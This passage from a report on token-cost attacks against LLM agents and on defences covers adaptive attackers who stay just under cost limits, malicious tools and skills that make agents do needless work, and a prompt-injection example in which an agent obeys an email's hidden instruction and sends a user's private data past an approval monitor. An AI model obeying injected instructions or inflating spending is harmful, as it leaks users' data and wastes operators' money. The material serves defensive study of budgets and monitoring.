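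When the attacker repeatedly added text to the history, the defence saved tokens but reduced the number of completed tasks. With Qwen, it lowered the success rate from 57% to 43%, a difference of about 18 tasks out of 127. With DeepSeek, it also lowered the success rate at the highest levels of this attack and of the error attack.

A recovery mechanism prevented many tasks from failing. The host sets aside 10% of the total budget for restarting interrupted subtasks from their last verified state, up to three times per task. Averaged over all levels of each attack, recovery raised the success rate from 21% to 58% for text added to the history, from 23% to 64% for long results and from 31% to 55% for false errors. The restarts used less than 40% of the reserve.

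It's unclear how much of the benefit requires the full system, because Chen and colleagues didn't compare it with a simple token ceiling. Their host also limits the size of tool results, which could account for much of the saving when those results are long. The approach also needs tasks that the operator can describe in advance and check against trusted records, such as refunds and bookings, so it doesn't suit an open-ended research assistant.

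### Reading the model's attention

Cost rules can't measure whether a long chain of reasoning is useful. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind the four rules, proposes a method called RADAR that is meant to do so. RADAR uses the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one.

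RADAR tracks how attention is divided between the prompt and the text generated so far, and whether the same words receive similar attention in both. A simple classifier uses the trend in the first measure, the level of the second and the number of tokens generated so far to assign the reasoning to one of four states: direct answering, useful reflection, excessive reflection or looping. RADAR therefore relies partly on the same signal as a cost rule, the length of the output.

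Across five models, the classifier was correct 89.8% of the time on average, measured by micro-F1, which here equals accuracy. The attention patterns showed signs of trouble before the text began to repeat. When RADAR detects excessive reflection or looping with enough confidence, it shifts the model's attention towards the pattern of normal reasoning instead of stopping the answer. This lowered the share of responses that ended in loops by an average of 9.8 percentage points and largely preserved performance on ordinary questions. A false alarm should therefore do less damage than one from a cost rule that ends the session.

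RADAR checks the model each time the combined length of prompt and output doubles. A loop that starts just after the check at 8,192 tokens would not be checked until 16,384. At Sonnet 5.5's output price, the tokens in between would cost about 8 cents, so an operator would still want to set a maximum output length.

The shop in the earlier examples couldn't use RADAR because it rents its model and can't see or change the attention weights. An operator running an open model could use it, and so could a provider. A provider has a direct financial reason to use it when customers pay a flat subscription fee, but a weaker one when they pay per token.

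## Tests with attackers who stay below the limit or use it up

The four cost rules stopped mostly recorded attacks, which can't react to a rule. A live attacker who knows or guesses the limit can spend slightly less than that in every session to avoid setting off an alarm. The attacker can also use up the limit so that the user's task fails or the service stops.

### Probing for an unknown limit

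Zhang and colleagues designed their adaptive attack for an attacker who controls a tool but doesn't know the limit. The tool returns small results at first. Whenever the agent calls it again, the attack program treats the last result as having stayed below the limit and makes the next one larger, while keeping a margin below its current estimate of the limit. Each call costs the victim less than in a direct attack, but the run should last longer.

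In the price comparison of the six attacks, only 5 of the 14 adaptive sessions cost more than $0.10, so the other 9 would have stayed within the moderate dollar limit. The median cost was $0.083, but a few expensive sessions raised the average to $0.34.

These figures don't show that the attack program can find a limit, because the cost rules can't have been active in this experiment. The most expensive adaptive session cost $1.37, far above even the relaxed limit of $0.50. An attack that stays below the dollar limit can also still trigger the other rules. In the replays, the growth rule would have stopped a recorded adaptive attack on its second call, after it had cost 0.8 cents.

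How much the attacker loses by being cautious depends on the model. The table compares median Cost Amplification Factors, the ratio of a session's total input to its first call's input, from groups of 5 to 11 sessions:

| Model | Legitimate sessions | Direct attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 5,778 | 440 |
| Mistral Large | 24 | 4,337 | 269 |
| Nemotron-120B | 55 | 3,600 | 1,426 |
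| Qwen-3-235B | 1 | 834 | 1,011 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35 | 107 | 331 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 | 40 | 119 |

On GPT-4o, the adaptive attack reached only 8% of the direct attack's factor, but on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B it reached about three times the direct attack's factor. Because direct attacks on Llama ended so early, an attacker might choose the adaptive attack there even if the operator had set no limit.

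### Seven runs built around known thresholds

Zhang and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows every threshold. They built seven sequences of calls and checked them offline against the moderate settings. Six avoided the growth rule, which had stopped nearly all the recorded attacks, and the seventh, a control, grew quickly.

In one sequence, the input grew by 9,999 tokens per call, one token less than the growth rule's absolute limit of 10,000. The rule also has a relative limit of three times the first call, so the sequence started with a large call to stay below it. If the first call had 5,000 tokens, the second would have 14,999 and the third 24,998. The third would trigger the prompt-size rule, which limits each call to 20,000 tokens. In the constructed sequence, that rule also fired on the third call, after $0.103 of spending. The same call had also crossed the dollar limit,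 so removing the prompt-size rule would not have delayed detection.

An attacker who controls only a tool's results can't make the first call larger, so this approach works only if the application already sends long instructions or the attacker can add text to the first call in some other way.

The tool-call rule stopped four other sequences, which kept growth low, for instance by spreading the work over several tools. The dollar rule stopped a sequence with a lot of output after it had spent $0.105, the most that any of the seven spent before a stop. The growth rule stopped the control, which would otherwise have spent $0.127 before the dollar rule stopped it.

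The sequences show that an attacker who avoids one rule can trigger another. But Zhang and colleagues built them to set off particular rules, and every sequence continued until a rule fired. An attacker who settles for nine cents can end the session before any rule fires. The thresholds were also fixed, so the test can't show how the rules would perform if an operator adjusted the thresholds to recent traffic and an attacker slowly changed that traffic.

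Which rule limits such an attacker depends partly on the model's price. The moderate settings allow 50,000 input tokens per session. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's price, these cost exactly 10 cents, which is also the dollar limit. At Mistral Small's price of $0.15 per million tokens, they cost less than a cent, so the token limit stops the run long before the dollar limit would. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, they cost 40 cents, so the run reaches the dollar limit first.

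Zhang and colleagues tested the approach with the large first call live on two services, running five sessions on each. On Mistral Small, the prompt-size rule stopped every session, and growth reached 11,431 tokens, exceeding the 10,000 that the offline version stayed below. Even an attacker who knows a threshold may therefore find it hard to stop just short of it.

On Cerebras, growth never exceeded 8,486 tokens, or 1.17 times the first call, so the growth rule did not fire. The dollar rule stopped all five sessions at the second call, after an average spend of 0.82 cents, but the researchers had lowered the dollar limit to 0.6 cents for this test. The ordinary moderate settings would have allowed the second call, which had roughly 15,700 tokens.

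### Small amounts that add up

A limit on each request can miss a session that becomes expensive gradually. In an example SC Media quotes from OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language model applications, the cost of a turn rises from roughly $0.001 at the start of a session to about $0.50 by turn 100, because the agent keeps processing a growing history. Each request stays within its own budget and triggers no rate limit, but many long sessions together cost hundreds of dollars.

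If each turn costs about half a cent more than the one before, a session of 100 turns costs about $25, and twelve sessions cost $300. A limit of 51 cents per request would never fire, but a limit of 10 cents on the running total would stop the session after seven turns, at 11 cents. An average web page costs about half a cent to read at Sonnet 5.5's price, so an agent could produce this increase just by reading one page per turn.

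A limit on each session has the same weakness when there are many sessions. Suppose an attacker spends $0.09 in each of 10,000 sessions:

10,000 × $0.09 = $900

No session reaches the 10-cent limit, so no alarm fires. The attacker could finish in a month with only 14 sessions an hour. Over the same number of sessions, the strict limit of 5 cents would still allow up to $500 in charges, and the relaxed limit of 50 cents would allow up to $5,000.

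Stopping every session doesn't end the spending if the attacker can start new ones. The rules stopped the direct attacks on Cerebras after each had cost 0.32 cents, but Zhang and colleagues projected that repeated sessions would still cost a total of $10 in about a day (1,441 minutes) at the observed rate. That is a small sum, but the model was cheap and the test ran only two sessions at a time.

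An operator therefore also needs totals that cover more than one session. The right total depends on how the attacker spreads the work. The table assumes that the host assigns the whole cost of a session to the malicious tool, if there is one, and divides the sessions evenly among the tools:

| How the attacker spreads 10,000 sessions | Cost per session | Cost per user | Cost per tool | Cost to the account |
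|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user who types the prompts | $0.09 | $900 | – | $900 |
| 10,000 real users and one malicious tool | $0.09 | $0.09 | $900 | $900 |
| 10,000 real users and 100 malicious tools | $0.09 | $0.09 | $9 | $900 |
| 10,000 false accounts and no tool | $0.09 | $0.09 | – | $900 |

Tracking total spending per user catches the single user but misses the malicious tool, because each of the tool's victims spends only nine cents. A total per tool reveals that tool unless the attacker divides the work among many tools. An attack that sends the agent from tool to tool within one session also keeps each tool's share small, but the session's total still rises.

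SC Media also reports that Jyotika Singh, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, advises operators to know how much each user, key and tool costs them. The provider reports usage by call, not by tool, so to work out a tool's cost, the host has to record how many tokens of that tool's results it sent with every call.

Spending on a stolen API key shows up only in the provider's records, and Forcepoint recommends a hard spending cap for each key.

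The account's total includes the spending from every case in the table, but also all legitimate use. Over 30 days, the $900 is $30 a day. An operator who normally spends $100 a day would probably notice that, while one who spends $5,000 a day would see a rise of 0.6%. If the account has a hard cap, small sessions also count towards it. About 5,600 sessions at nine cents each, all below the session limit, would use up the shop's $500 monthly cap and shut down its chatbot.

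### What false accounts do to a limit per user

If each user can spend L dollars a day, an attacker with N false accounts can spend N × L dollars a day.

If the shop limits each user to $1 a day, one account can run 11 sessions at nine cents each, which cost 99 cents a day or $29.70 in 30 days. With 31 accounts, the attacker could run up $900 in charges in that time without reaching the limit on any of them. If the attacker had 10,000 accounts, each would need only one session and would look like a customer who tried the chatbot once.

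Halving the limit would double the number of accounts the attacker needs, but would also halve how much each real customer can use. The operator may do better to make accounts harder to create, for instance by asking for a payment card, or to give new accounts a smaller limit until they have some history. The operator could also set one combined limit for all accounts created in the past week. That would contain a wave of fake accounts, but the attacker could use up the combined limit and lock out real new customers.

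The experiments in this section measured single sessions or tasks, so they don't show how well these measures work against someone with many accounts.

### Spending everything the limit allows

Forcepoint simulated a research assistant that reads a poisoned source, which keeps suggesting further subtopics. Without a call budget or depth limit, the assistant made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. Forcepoint had set both the price of two cents per call and the maximum of 500 calls for the demonstration, and the assistant reached that maximum. With a call budget, a depth limit and a rule that stops runs that branch too much, it made only one call, at a simulated cost of two cents, but it probably did little research.

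Zhou and colleagues tested limits on tokens and on tool calls against their altered tools. The limits reduced the maximum cost, but the attack stayed effective on most models, even when the limits were tight, because it adjusted to use as much of the budget as possible. Only runs with a correct answer counted as successes, so the tool had to return its real result before the budget ran out.

An attack can be effective in this sense and still do much less damage than before. At Sonnet 5.5's price, a limit of 10,000 output tokens would cut the output cost of an average attack on Mistral Large from 57 cents to at most 10 cents. But the honest tool needed only 87 output tokens on average, so the attack could still produce 115 times the normal output. A single limit for all tasks has to be high enough for the longest one, which lets an attacker use far more tokens than a short task needs.

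Zheng and Chen tested a limit based on each task's normal use. They took their most expensive malicious skills, the instruction files that add needless checks and reports to a coding task, and ran them through a proxy that counted output tokens. The proxy allowed twice as much output as the average of three runs with the original skill. The table gives total token use, input and output together, as a multiple of those normal runs:

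| Coding agent and model | Average token use, no cap | Average token use, with cap | Tasks completed, no cap | Tasks completed, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7-Flash | 9.3× | 1.36× | 80% | 62% |
| Claude Code, GLM-5 | 5.4× | 1.24× | 92% | 48% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.1× | 1.39× | 92% | 68% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 6.0× | 1.34× | 88% | 64% |

The cap removed most of the extra cost, but it also let the attacks stop many tasks from finishing. With GLM-5, the agent completed 24 of the 50 tasks under the cap, compared with 46 when the same attacks ran without it. The cap would therefore hinder an attacker who wanted to run up the bill but help one who wanted to disrupt the user's work.

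Retries can restore part of the extra cost. If the user reruns each failed task until it succeeds, and every attempt has the same chance of success, each completed task costs roughly 2.0 to 2.6 times as much as a normal run (the average multiples divided by the completion rates), compared with 5.9 to 11.6 times without the cap. Some tasks might fail every time, though, and the user could keep paying for retries. A budget that covers the task and all its retries would prevent this.

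Zheng and Chen developed these skills without a cap, so the attacks aren't adapted to one. Some of their attack types place the extra work before the main task and others place it afterwards. The order probably matters a lot under a cap, because extra work done first can use up the tokens the task needs, while if it comes last, the task may already be finished when the cap is reached.

### How many calls, but not whose

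*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses formal proofs to examine a similar problem of order. In one example, an agent answers email for a user named Alice. The agent follows a plan fixed in advance, and a trusted program called a monitor decides whether to allow each tool call. The agent needs Alice's approval to send a message, and each approval permits one send call with any content.

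1. The agent reads an email from an attacker, which contains an instruction to send Alice's private data.
2. Alice approves the reply that she wants to send.
3. Before the agent sends it, the model follows the attacker's instruction and makes its own send call.
4. The monitor allows this call, because an approval is available, and the data goes to the attacker.
5. The agent tries to send Alice's reply, and the monitor refuses because the approval has been used.

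The approval works like a budget of one call. The monitor enforces it correctly, since only one message leaves, but the budget limits how many calls the agent may make, not whether they come from the plan or the attacker. A token budget has the same gap, because it counts tokens used on a malicious skill's fake check the same as tokens used on the user's work.

Dongol's framework includes several ways to close the gap. Alice could approve the exact text of the reply, so the attacker couldn't use her approval to send anything else. The agent could use up its budget before it reads untrusted content, which would leave nothing for an injected call. Or the monitor could withdraw the sending tool as soon as the agent reads the email, but then the agent couldn't answer it.

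These proofs cover leaks of private data, not cost or unfinished work. A monitor that refused every call would be secure by that standard, and Dongol notes that a separate check is needed to see whether the agent still completes its tasks. For token budgets, the closest equivalent of approving an exact reply is to reserve part of the budget for the steps the task requires.

Who can change the budget also matters. Zhang and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which the provider sets a maximum for the account, the operator divides it among applications and tasks, and users may set tighter limits for their own tasks. The tightest limit applies, and nobody can raise a limit set at a higher level. A study of agent wallets from Cornell Tech and Yale also supports the general point that a limit does not constrain an agent that can raise it.

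## What cost rules cost: false alarms, interrupted work and late warnings

Because attacks are rare in most applications, even an accurate cost rule can stop far more customers than attackers.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose an application handles 100,000 sessions a day, 10 of them are attacks, and a cost rule catches all 10. If the rule also fires on 0.19% of harmless sessions, the rate at which the moderate growth rule of Zhang and colleagues fired on harmless runs, it raises about 190 false alarms a day. Only about one in twenty alarms would then be real.

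The share changes a lot with the number of attacks and the false alarm rate:

| Attacks per 100,000 sessions | False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19% | 190 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.19% | 190 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 1,400 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.19% | 188 | 84% |

The 1.4% comes from the same experiment. The growth rule never fired in the main run of 210 harmless scenarios, but a rule with a true false alarm rate of up to 1.4% could plausibly also have raised no false alarms in a run of that size.

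What the operator should do about an alarm depends on this share. Let p be the share of alarms that are real, S the money saved by stopping an attack, and H the harm done by stopping a legitimate session. Stopping on every alarm pays only if

p × S > (1 − p) × H.

If one alarm in twenty is real, automatic stopping saves money only when S, the saving from stopping an attack, is more than 19 times H, the cost of interrupting a customer. The median direct attack cost $1.29, and the growth rule stopped the replayed attacks after about 4% of their full cost, so a stop would save about $1.24. H would therefore have to be less than 6.5 cents. With 1,000 attacks a day, the same calculation raises that limit to about $6.60, which makes stopping much easier to justify.

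Milder responses do less harm when the alarm is false. Logging doesn't interrupt the user and may reveal that one tool appears in many alarms, but the attack carries on. Slowing the session limits its spending per minute. The delay hardly matters for an agent that works overnight, but it would annoy someone waiting for a chatbot. Asking the user to confirm works well if the trigger is in a document or tool, because the user is honest and can see that a weather lookup shouldn't take 30 calls. It doesn't help if the user is the attacker, or if the agent runs on a schedule and nobody is there to answer.

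Microsoft builds this kind of gradual response into TokenOps, its open-source system for controlling what agents spend. At about 80% of a run's budget, TokenOps can switch the agent to a cheaper model, shorten the prompt or tell the agent to answer with what it already has. It stops the run only as a last resort, because stopping a legitimate run causes the outage the operator wanted to avoid. Switching to a cheaper model would not stop an attack, but would make it less expensive. Moving from GPT-6.2 Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, cuts the cost per token to a quarter.

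The operator can also use the cost rule to choose which sessions get a second, closer check. Suppose that check costs 2 cents per session, recognises nine attacks in ten and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. Of the 200 alarms, it would confirm 9 real ones and 9 or 10 false ones, so about half of the confirmed alarms would be real. Checking only those 200 sessions would cost $4 a day, compared with $2,000 for all 100,000.

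This helps only if the second check examines something that differs between attacks and difficult legitimate tasks. The GPT-4o judge in the ReasoningBomb experiment would be a poor choice, because it flagged puzzle attacks about as rarely as competition maths. A better check might test whether the extra spending has advanced the user's task.

### Trials with long workflows

Zhang and colleagues tested their rules on long but harmless work. The moderate tool-call rule, which allows five consecutive turns with tools, interrupted all 60 test workflows at the sixth turn. This was predictable, since each workflow had 8 to 12 steps, but it shows how badly a limit can fit work it wasn't set for.

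They then changed the rule to enforce the limit on consecutive turns only if the agent's history is also growing abnormally. The new version interrupted none of the 60 workflows, although the dollar limit still stopped 7. The full set of rules still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. However, the growth and prompt-size rules fired first in every attack, so the replay provides little evidence of how well the new tool-call rule works by itself.

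For the dollar limit, they tried releasing money as the task progresses. A session starts with a limit of 10 cents. The limit rises to 13 cents when the host has verified seven of the task's ten milestones, and to 16 cents when it has verified all ten. Claims of progress by the model or a tool don't count. The trial used 24 workflows on Mistral Small 4, each run once under a fixed limit of 10 cents and once under the rising limit, with the other three rules switched off:

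| | Fixed limit | Rising limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Stopped by the limit before finishing | 9 | 0 |
| Failed because of a tool | 2 | 2 |
| Mean cost per session | $0.099 | $0.113 |
| Total cost divided by completed tasks | $0.18 | $0.12 |

The rising limit cost 14% more per session than the fixed limit but a third less per completed task, because the operator also pays for sessions that the fixed limit cuts off.

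Some of the difference came from prompt caching. The two versions of each task took turns going first, and whichever ran first started with a cold cache. With the fixed limit, 4 of 12 tasks succeeded when that version ran first and 9 of 12 when it ran second. With the rising limit, 11 of 12 succeeded in either position, so its advantage with a warm cache was two tasks in twelve. The 10-cent limit was evidently so close to the normal cost of these tasks that the cost of re-reading the history could determine whether a task finished.

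The trial also had no group with a fixed limit of 16 cents, which might have let just as many tasks finish. A rising limit should work better than that fixed limit under attack, because an attacker who prevents any verified progress could spend only about 10 cents instead of 16. The trial included no attacks, so it didn't measure this advantage. An attacker who lets the task advance could still unlock the extra money.

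A second, smaller trial on Cerebras had similar results. With the rising limit, agents completed 9 of 12 tasks, and the limit caused none of the three failures. Zhang and colleagues also applied a fixed 10-cent limit to the recorded sessions and found that it would have allowed 7 completions and stopped 2 tasks early. The rising limit, like the subtask budgets of Chen and colleagues, suits only tasks whose progress the host can check.

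### Defences that cut off long answers

Single long answers raise the same difficulty. In *ThinkTrap*, Li and colleagues tested limits on output length on a server with four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, an older consumer model, while sending it ten attack prompts per minute. A limit of 1,024 tokens barely helped, and the server still slowed down significantly at 256. Only a limit of 128 tokens kept it stable. That limit would cut off the shop chatbot's ordinary 400-token reply less than a third of the way through.

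They conclude that limiting output is a poor defence, but the result depends heavily on the server. Ten answers a minute of 256 tokens each require only about 43 tokens per second, and a server that struggles with that load has little capacity for real users either. In Miao and colleagues' simulated service, by contrast, a limit of 8,192 tokens removed most of the backlog.

Li and colleagues tested two further defences on a larger server with eight Ascend processors. One counted how often sequences of four tokens recurred and ended answers that repeated themselves too much. It delayed the collapse of the service by only a few tens of attack prompts, because the long answers repeated the same ideas in different words. Checking every answer also reduced the server's throughput from the start. A stricter version might catch more attacks, but Li and colleagues warn in their conference slides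 that it could also cut short genuine long answers.

The other defence gave each request a turn of, for example, 1,024 tokens, then saved its state and sent it to the back of the queue. This kept the service running against one attacker, but it repeatedly interrupted answers to users' long maths problems and planning tasks. With a 1,024-token turn, a 12,000-token answer needs 12 turns, and a 400-token reply needs one. Several attackers at once could still fill the queue and delay everyone. For an operator under attack, slow long answers are probably better than an outage, and a queue lets them finish eventually, unlike a hard maximum.

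### Acting before the call, after it or when the bill arrives

A cost rule can act before a call, after a call or once billing data arrives. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, which also catalogues reported budget overruns, sorts defences into three layers by where they work:

- In the compile-time layer, the compiler, which turns source code into a program, rejects code that copies a budget or spends it twice. Khan built this layer in the programming language Rust.
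- In the software layer, a program adds up spending while the agent runs and stops it when the total passes a limit.
- In the transport layer, a payment gateway between the agent and the service refuses requests when a prepaid wallet is empty.

The compiler protects against bookkeeping errors, but it can't determine in advance what a call will cost. Khan's system therefore also reserves an estimated maximum cost before each call, as Chen and colleagues' host does with tokens. Many rules in the software layer only check the total after the call.

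Khan compared the approaches on an agent that kept retrying a failed step, with a limit of 2 cents. Five other set-ups, three that limited the number of steps or turns and two that added up dollars after each call, exceeded the limit in all 30 of their runs. The Rust system never exceeded it. Khan cautions that the 30 runs were nearly identical because the model's randomness was turned off, and relies more on 160 varied runs that also stayed within the limit. But a four-line Python counter that used the same estimate did equally well with a single agent. The benefit came from reserving the money before each call, which an operator can do in any language.

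The compiler matters more when several agents share a budget. In another of Khan's experiments, three agents started together with a joint budget of 0.06 cents, and each made a call that cost 0.023 cents. In all 30 runs, all three checked the budget before any of them had recorded its spending, so together they spent 0.069 cents. A lock that lets only one agent at a time check and reserve money prevents this error if the programmer remembers to add it, whereas the Rust compiler rejects the faulty version automatically.

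Microsoft made a related mistake while testing TokenOps. Two agents worked on one task with a $2 budget, but each tracked only its own spending, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. Microsoft moved the count to a ledger that both agents share. Reading the ledger requires a network request, so by default TokenOps reads a local copy before each call and updates the ledger just after it. This is faster, but two agents that call at the same moment may both rely on an old total.

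Billing data arrives much later. AWS Budgets, Amazon's alert service for cloud spending, updates its information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. Amazon's documentation, quoted by Logan Kelly in a post for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, also warns that a notification can arrive some time after the charge. An attack costing $8 a minute, the full rate of Anthropic's Start tier in the first section, could run up $3,840 to $5,760 between two updates. AWS also has quotas and permission policies that can refuse a request immediately, but Kelly notes that these don't account for what a particular run has already cost.

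| When the rule acts | How far spending can exceed the limit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before a call, with a reservation | Not at all, if the estimate and prices are right | Refuses some calls that the budget could have covered |
| After a call | By the cost of one call, or several if agents run in parallel | Can't recover an expensive call |
| When billing data arrives | By hours of spending | May affect everything on the account |

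A hard spending cap like Anthropic's can stop a runaway agent, but it also stops everyone else's runs under the same cap. Microsoft argues that a monthly cap can't stop a runaway agent, because the total is known only after the run has finished. This is true of many billing alerts, but not of hard caps. With either, the operator can't tell from the total alone which run was responsible.

In Microsoft's test of TokenOps, the average cost of a run fell from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 of 27 to 26 of 27. Microsoft compared TokenOps with agents that had no spending controls and counted a run as a success only if it stayed within the cap, which favours a system that enforces one. TokenOps doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so some of the cheaper runs may have produced worse work. Microsoft has not yet measured how often the system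 stops a run it should have left alone.

### The price of reserving money

Reserving money for the maximum output length sets aside more than most answers cost. In the earlier run that grows by 800 tokens per round, a 10-cent limit checked after each call stops the agent after 11 calls. If the host instead reserved the cost of 4,096 output tokens, or 4.1 cents, before each call, it would refuse the eighth call, when the input had cost only 4.8 cents. The reservation prevents an overshoot, but the agent can't use about half of the money.

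Input is also hard to price in advance, because the host doesn't know exactly how the provider will split the text into tokens. Khan's default method for Anthropic's models estimates the number of tokens from the length of the text and doubles the result for safety. In Khan's measurements, the reservations were 4–6 times the actual cost. The mean ratio over 5,190 calls was 6.2 and the median 2.5, so the ratio was much higher for some calls than for others.

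There are two ways to reduce the excess. An estimator that adapts to earlier calls brought the median down to 2.11 without adding delay. Alternatively, the host can ask the provider to count the tokens first, which brings the reservation close to the actual cost but adds 939 to 1,749 milliseconds to each call. A chatbot user might tolerate one extra second, but an agent that makes 40 calls in a row would be delayed by 38 to 70 seconds.

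An excessive reservation costs the operator money directly only if the operator has to pay in advance. Khan gives the example of a prepaid service with 1,000 sessions a day at an average cost of 50 cents, which would have to set aside $3,000 a day to spend $500. An operator who pays afterwards doesn't tie up any cash, but the rule still blocks calls that the budget could have covered. If the rule reserves six times the actual cost, a 2-cent call needs a 12-cent reservation, so a 10-cent limit would block it even at the start of a session.

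The same thing happened in a test with Rig, an existing agent framework. Khan gave an agent 40 tasks and a limit of 5 cents. The system allowed 22 tasks, refused the other 18 and spent 4.04 cents. The unspent money would have covered about five more tasks at the average cost of those it allowed.

The problem is worst when several agents split a small budget. When Khan divided the 0.06 cents from the earlier experiment equally between three agents, each agent's 0.02 cents was less than the 0.031 cents reserved for a call. The system therefore refused all three calls, though the full budget could have paid for two. With 0.1 cents to share, all three calls went through and cost 0.069 cents in total. Both runs would pass a test that checks only whether spending stays below the limit.

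### When the meter is incomplete or wrong

Khan's guarantee covers spending the provider reports, and it depends on the provider respecting the maximum output length. Khan warns that this condition fails for reasoning models whose hidden reasoning tokens don't count towards the maximum. A reservation based on the maximum can then be too small, even if the price and input count are exact. Khan recommends using the provider's own controls on reasoning as the main limit and the host's budget as a backup. Initial settings for such budgets have been wrong by a factor of about ten. Khan also describes OpenAI's newer setting for completion tokens as a hard cap that its servers enforce, so operators need to check what each maximum covers.

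Stopping an answer halfway can also leave a gap in the record. When a model sends its answer piece by piece, the token count may arrive only at the end, so a host that cancels the answer might never receive it. A cost rule that cancels runaway answers can therefore leave out the calls that are most important to count. The host could enter its own estimate until it can compare the total with the bill.

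An agent may also spend money on things other than model calls. Kelly points out that an agent with access to a cloud account can rent servers through a tool call, and those charges never appear in the token count. If the request to rent a server takes 500 tokens, the token meter will record a fraction of a cent whether the server costs $1 or $1,000 a day. Tools like this need a separate spending limit or a person's approval.

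Even a complete token count comes from the company that sends the bill. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether outside audits would detect a provider that exaggerated its counts. They played the dishonest provider themselves, so their results show how well the audits work and are not evidence that any real provider overcharges.

In the first audit, the customer can't see the reasoning. The provider divides it into blocks of 256 tokens and commits to them with digital fingerprints, so that it can't change them later. An auditor then checks whether a sample of the blocks fits the answer in meaning. Copies of honest reasoning fit as well as the originals. By copying the whole text repeatedly, Hoque and colleagues inflated the count by 1,469% on average without detection, which would turn a $100 charge for reasoning into $1,569. When identical blocks were rejected,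 they added a few tokens to each copy to change its fingerprint and could still inflate the count by 687%.

A second audit uses the question and the answer to predict how long the hidden reasoning should be. The provider can change this prediction because it writes the answer. Rewriting answers in a longer style raised the predicted length by 30% on average, and inflation reached 247% when the auditor also relied on training data the provider had manipulated.

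Showing customers the full reasoning makes it harder for a provider to cheat but doesn't rule it out. The same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way, and a provider can mix overstated counts with understated ones to pass a statistical test. Hoque and colleagues still inflated counts by 50.85% this way. They argue that an audit needs evidence that the provider doesn't control, such as a rerun by a third party or a cryptographic proof of the computation.

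A spending limit would hold down the bill from a dishonest provider, because the bill and the limit use the same inflated token counts. But it would stop legitimate work sooner. With 50.85% inflation, a 10-cent limit would end a session after 6.6 cents of real usage. An operator who saw costs rise might also blame an attacker or a tool for tokens that the model never produced. Comparing token counts for the same tasks across providers could help reveal inflation, but models differ so much in how long they reason that a higher count is only weak evidence.

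### What usage records reveal about users

An operator has to keep detailed records to find out which user or tool causes a high bill. TokenOps labels every call with its run, agent and step, and lets an operator set budgets for groups of users. Kelly quotes a developer who labeled every request with its agent, task, user and team.

These records can be sensitive even if they contain none of the conversation. Suppose a company's assistant has separate tools for payroll, legal questions and health benefits. A record that one employee called the health-benefits tool eleven times at two in the morning suggests a lot about that employee, and a manager who receives the cost report might see it. Token counts could even show which document the employee read, if the tool returns only a few documents and each has a different length.

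A cost rule doesn't need most of this detail. To enforce a daily limit per user, the host needs one running total for each user. To find an expensive tool, it needs a total for each tool, without the users' names. It can keep the two sets of totals separately, so that neither shows which tools each user used.

Investigating an alarm does require a record of the session's steps. The host could keep this record while the session runs and delete it at the end unless a rule has raised an alarm. In the example with 100,000 sessions a day, it would keep detailed records of 200, but 190 of those would belong to users who had done nothing wrong. If the closer check means an employee reads the conversation, those users lose more privacy than everyone else because their work was expensive.

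Deleting records early also helps an attacker who stays below the limit in each of thousands of sessions. By the time the monthly total looks wrong, the host has deleted the details that could explain it. Keeping the details for a few weeks, with restricted access and codes in place of names, would make such an attack easier to trace. To block anyone, the operator would still need a key linking the codes to real accounts, and whoever holds that key can identify every user in the records.

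## What has been observed in deployed systems

Most public accounts of runaway bills describe either an agent that accidentally ran out of control or a stolen API key. Neither requires the puzzles, planted documents or malicious tools that researchers built for their experiments. The accounts show how large a bill can grow before anyone notices, but not how often this happens.

### A catalogue of overruns

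Khan catalogues 63 confirmed overruns that users of agent software reported on GitHub. The catalogue covers 21 projects, from 2023 to April 2026. Its other 47 entries are 28 gaps that project maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

Khan looked for reports of runaway cost in agent projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, keeping only projects that offered a budget setting or had a fault report whose title mentioned runaway cost. Khan then searched their fault reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". A report qualified if it gave a dollar loss or an increase in tokens, described a specific mechanism, or drew an acknowledgement from a maintainer.

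A second person, who hadn't seen the original labels, classified the entries again as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements or feature requests. The new labels matched the originals in 101 of 113 ratings. This agreement doesn't directly confirm the figure of 63, because Khan separated confirmed overruns from the other entries in another step, and readers can't reproduce that split by filtering on the published labels.

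The catalogue also sorts all 110 entries by what went wrong:

| Kind of failure | Entries | Agent frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps retrying a failed step | 27 | 12 |
| The software hides costs or miscounts them | 22 | 9 |
| The history or prompt keeps growing | 13 | 7 |
| Stored data adds to the cost | 13 | 5 |
| A budget limit is missing or broken | 12 | 6 |
| One agent hands work to several others | 11 | 6 |
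| The software drops settings meant for the provider | 6 | 3 |
| Images or other media inflate the input | 6 | 2 |

These counts are rough. Khan reports only moderate agreement between two raters on the categories, but elsewhere in the paper says that a single rater assigned them.

One user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending, the largest loss in the catalogue and most of its monetary total. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent had got stuck in a loop while compacting its history, a step meant to make later calls cheaper. The developers fixed the fault within two days of the report, but the record of a second, similar report refers to at least ten more reports of the same pattern. In Mastra, an agent framework, a model that observes the agent's work received up to 2 million tokens in a single call. A call of that size would cost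 $4 at Claude Sonnet 5.5's input price.

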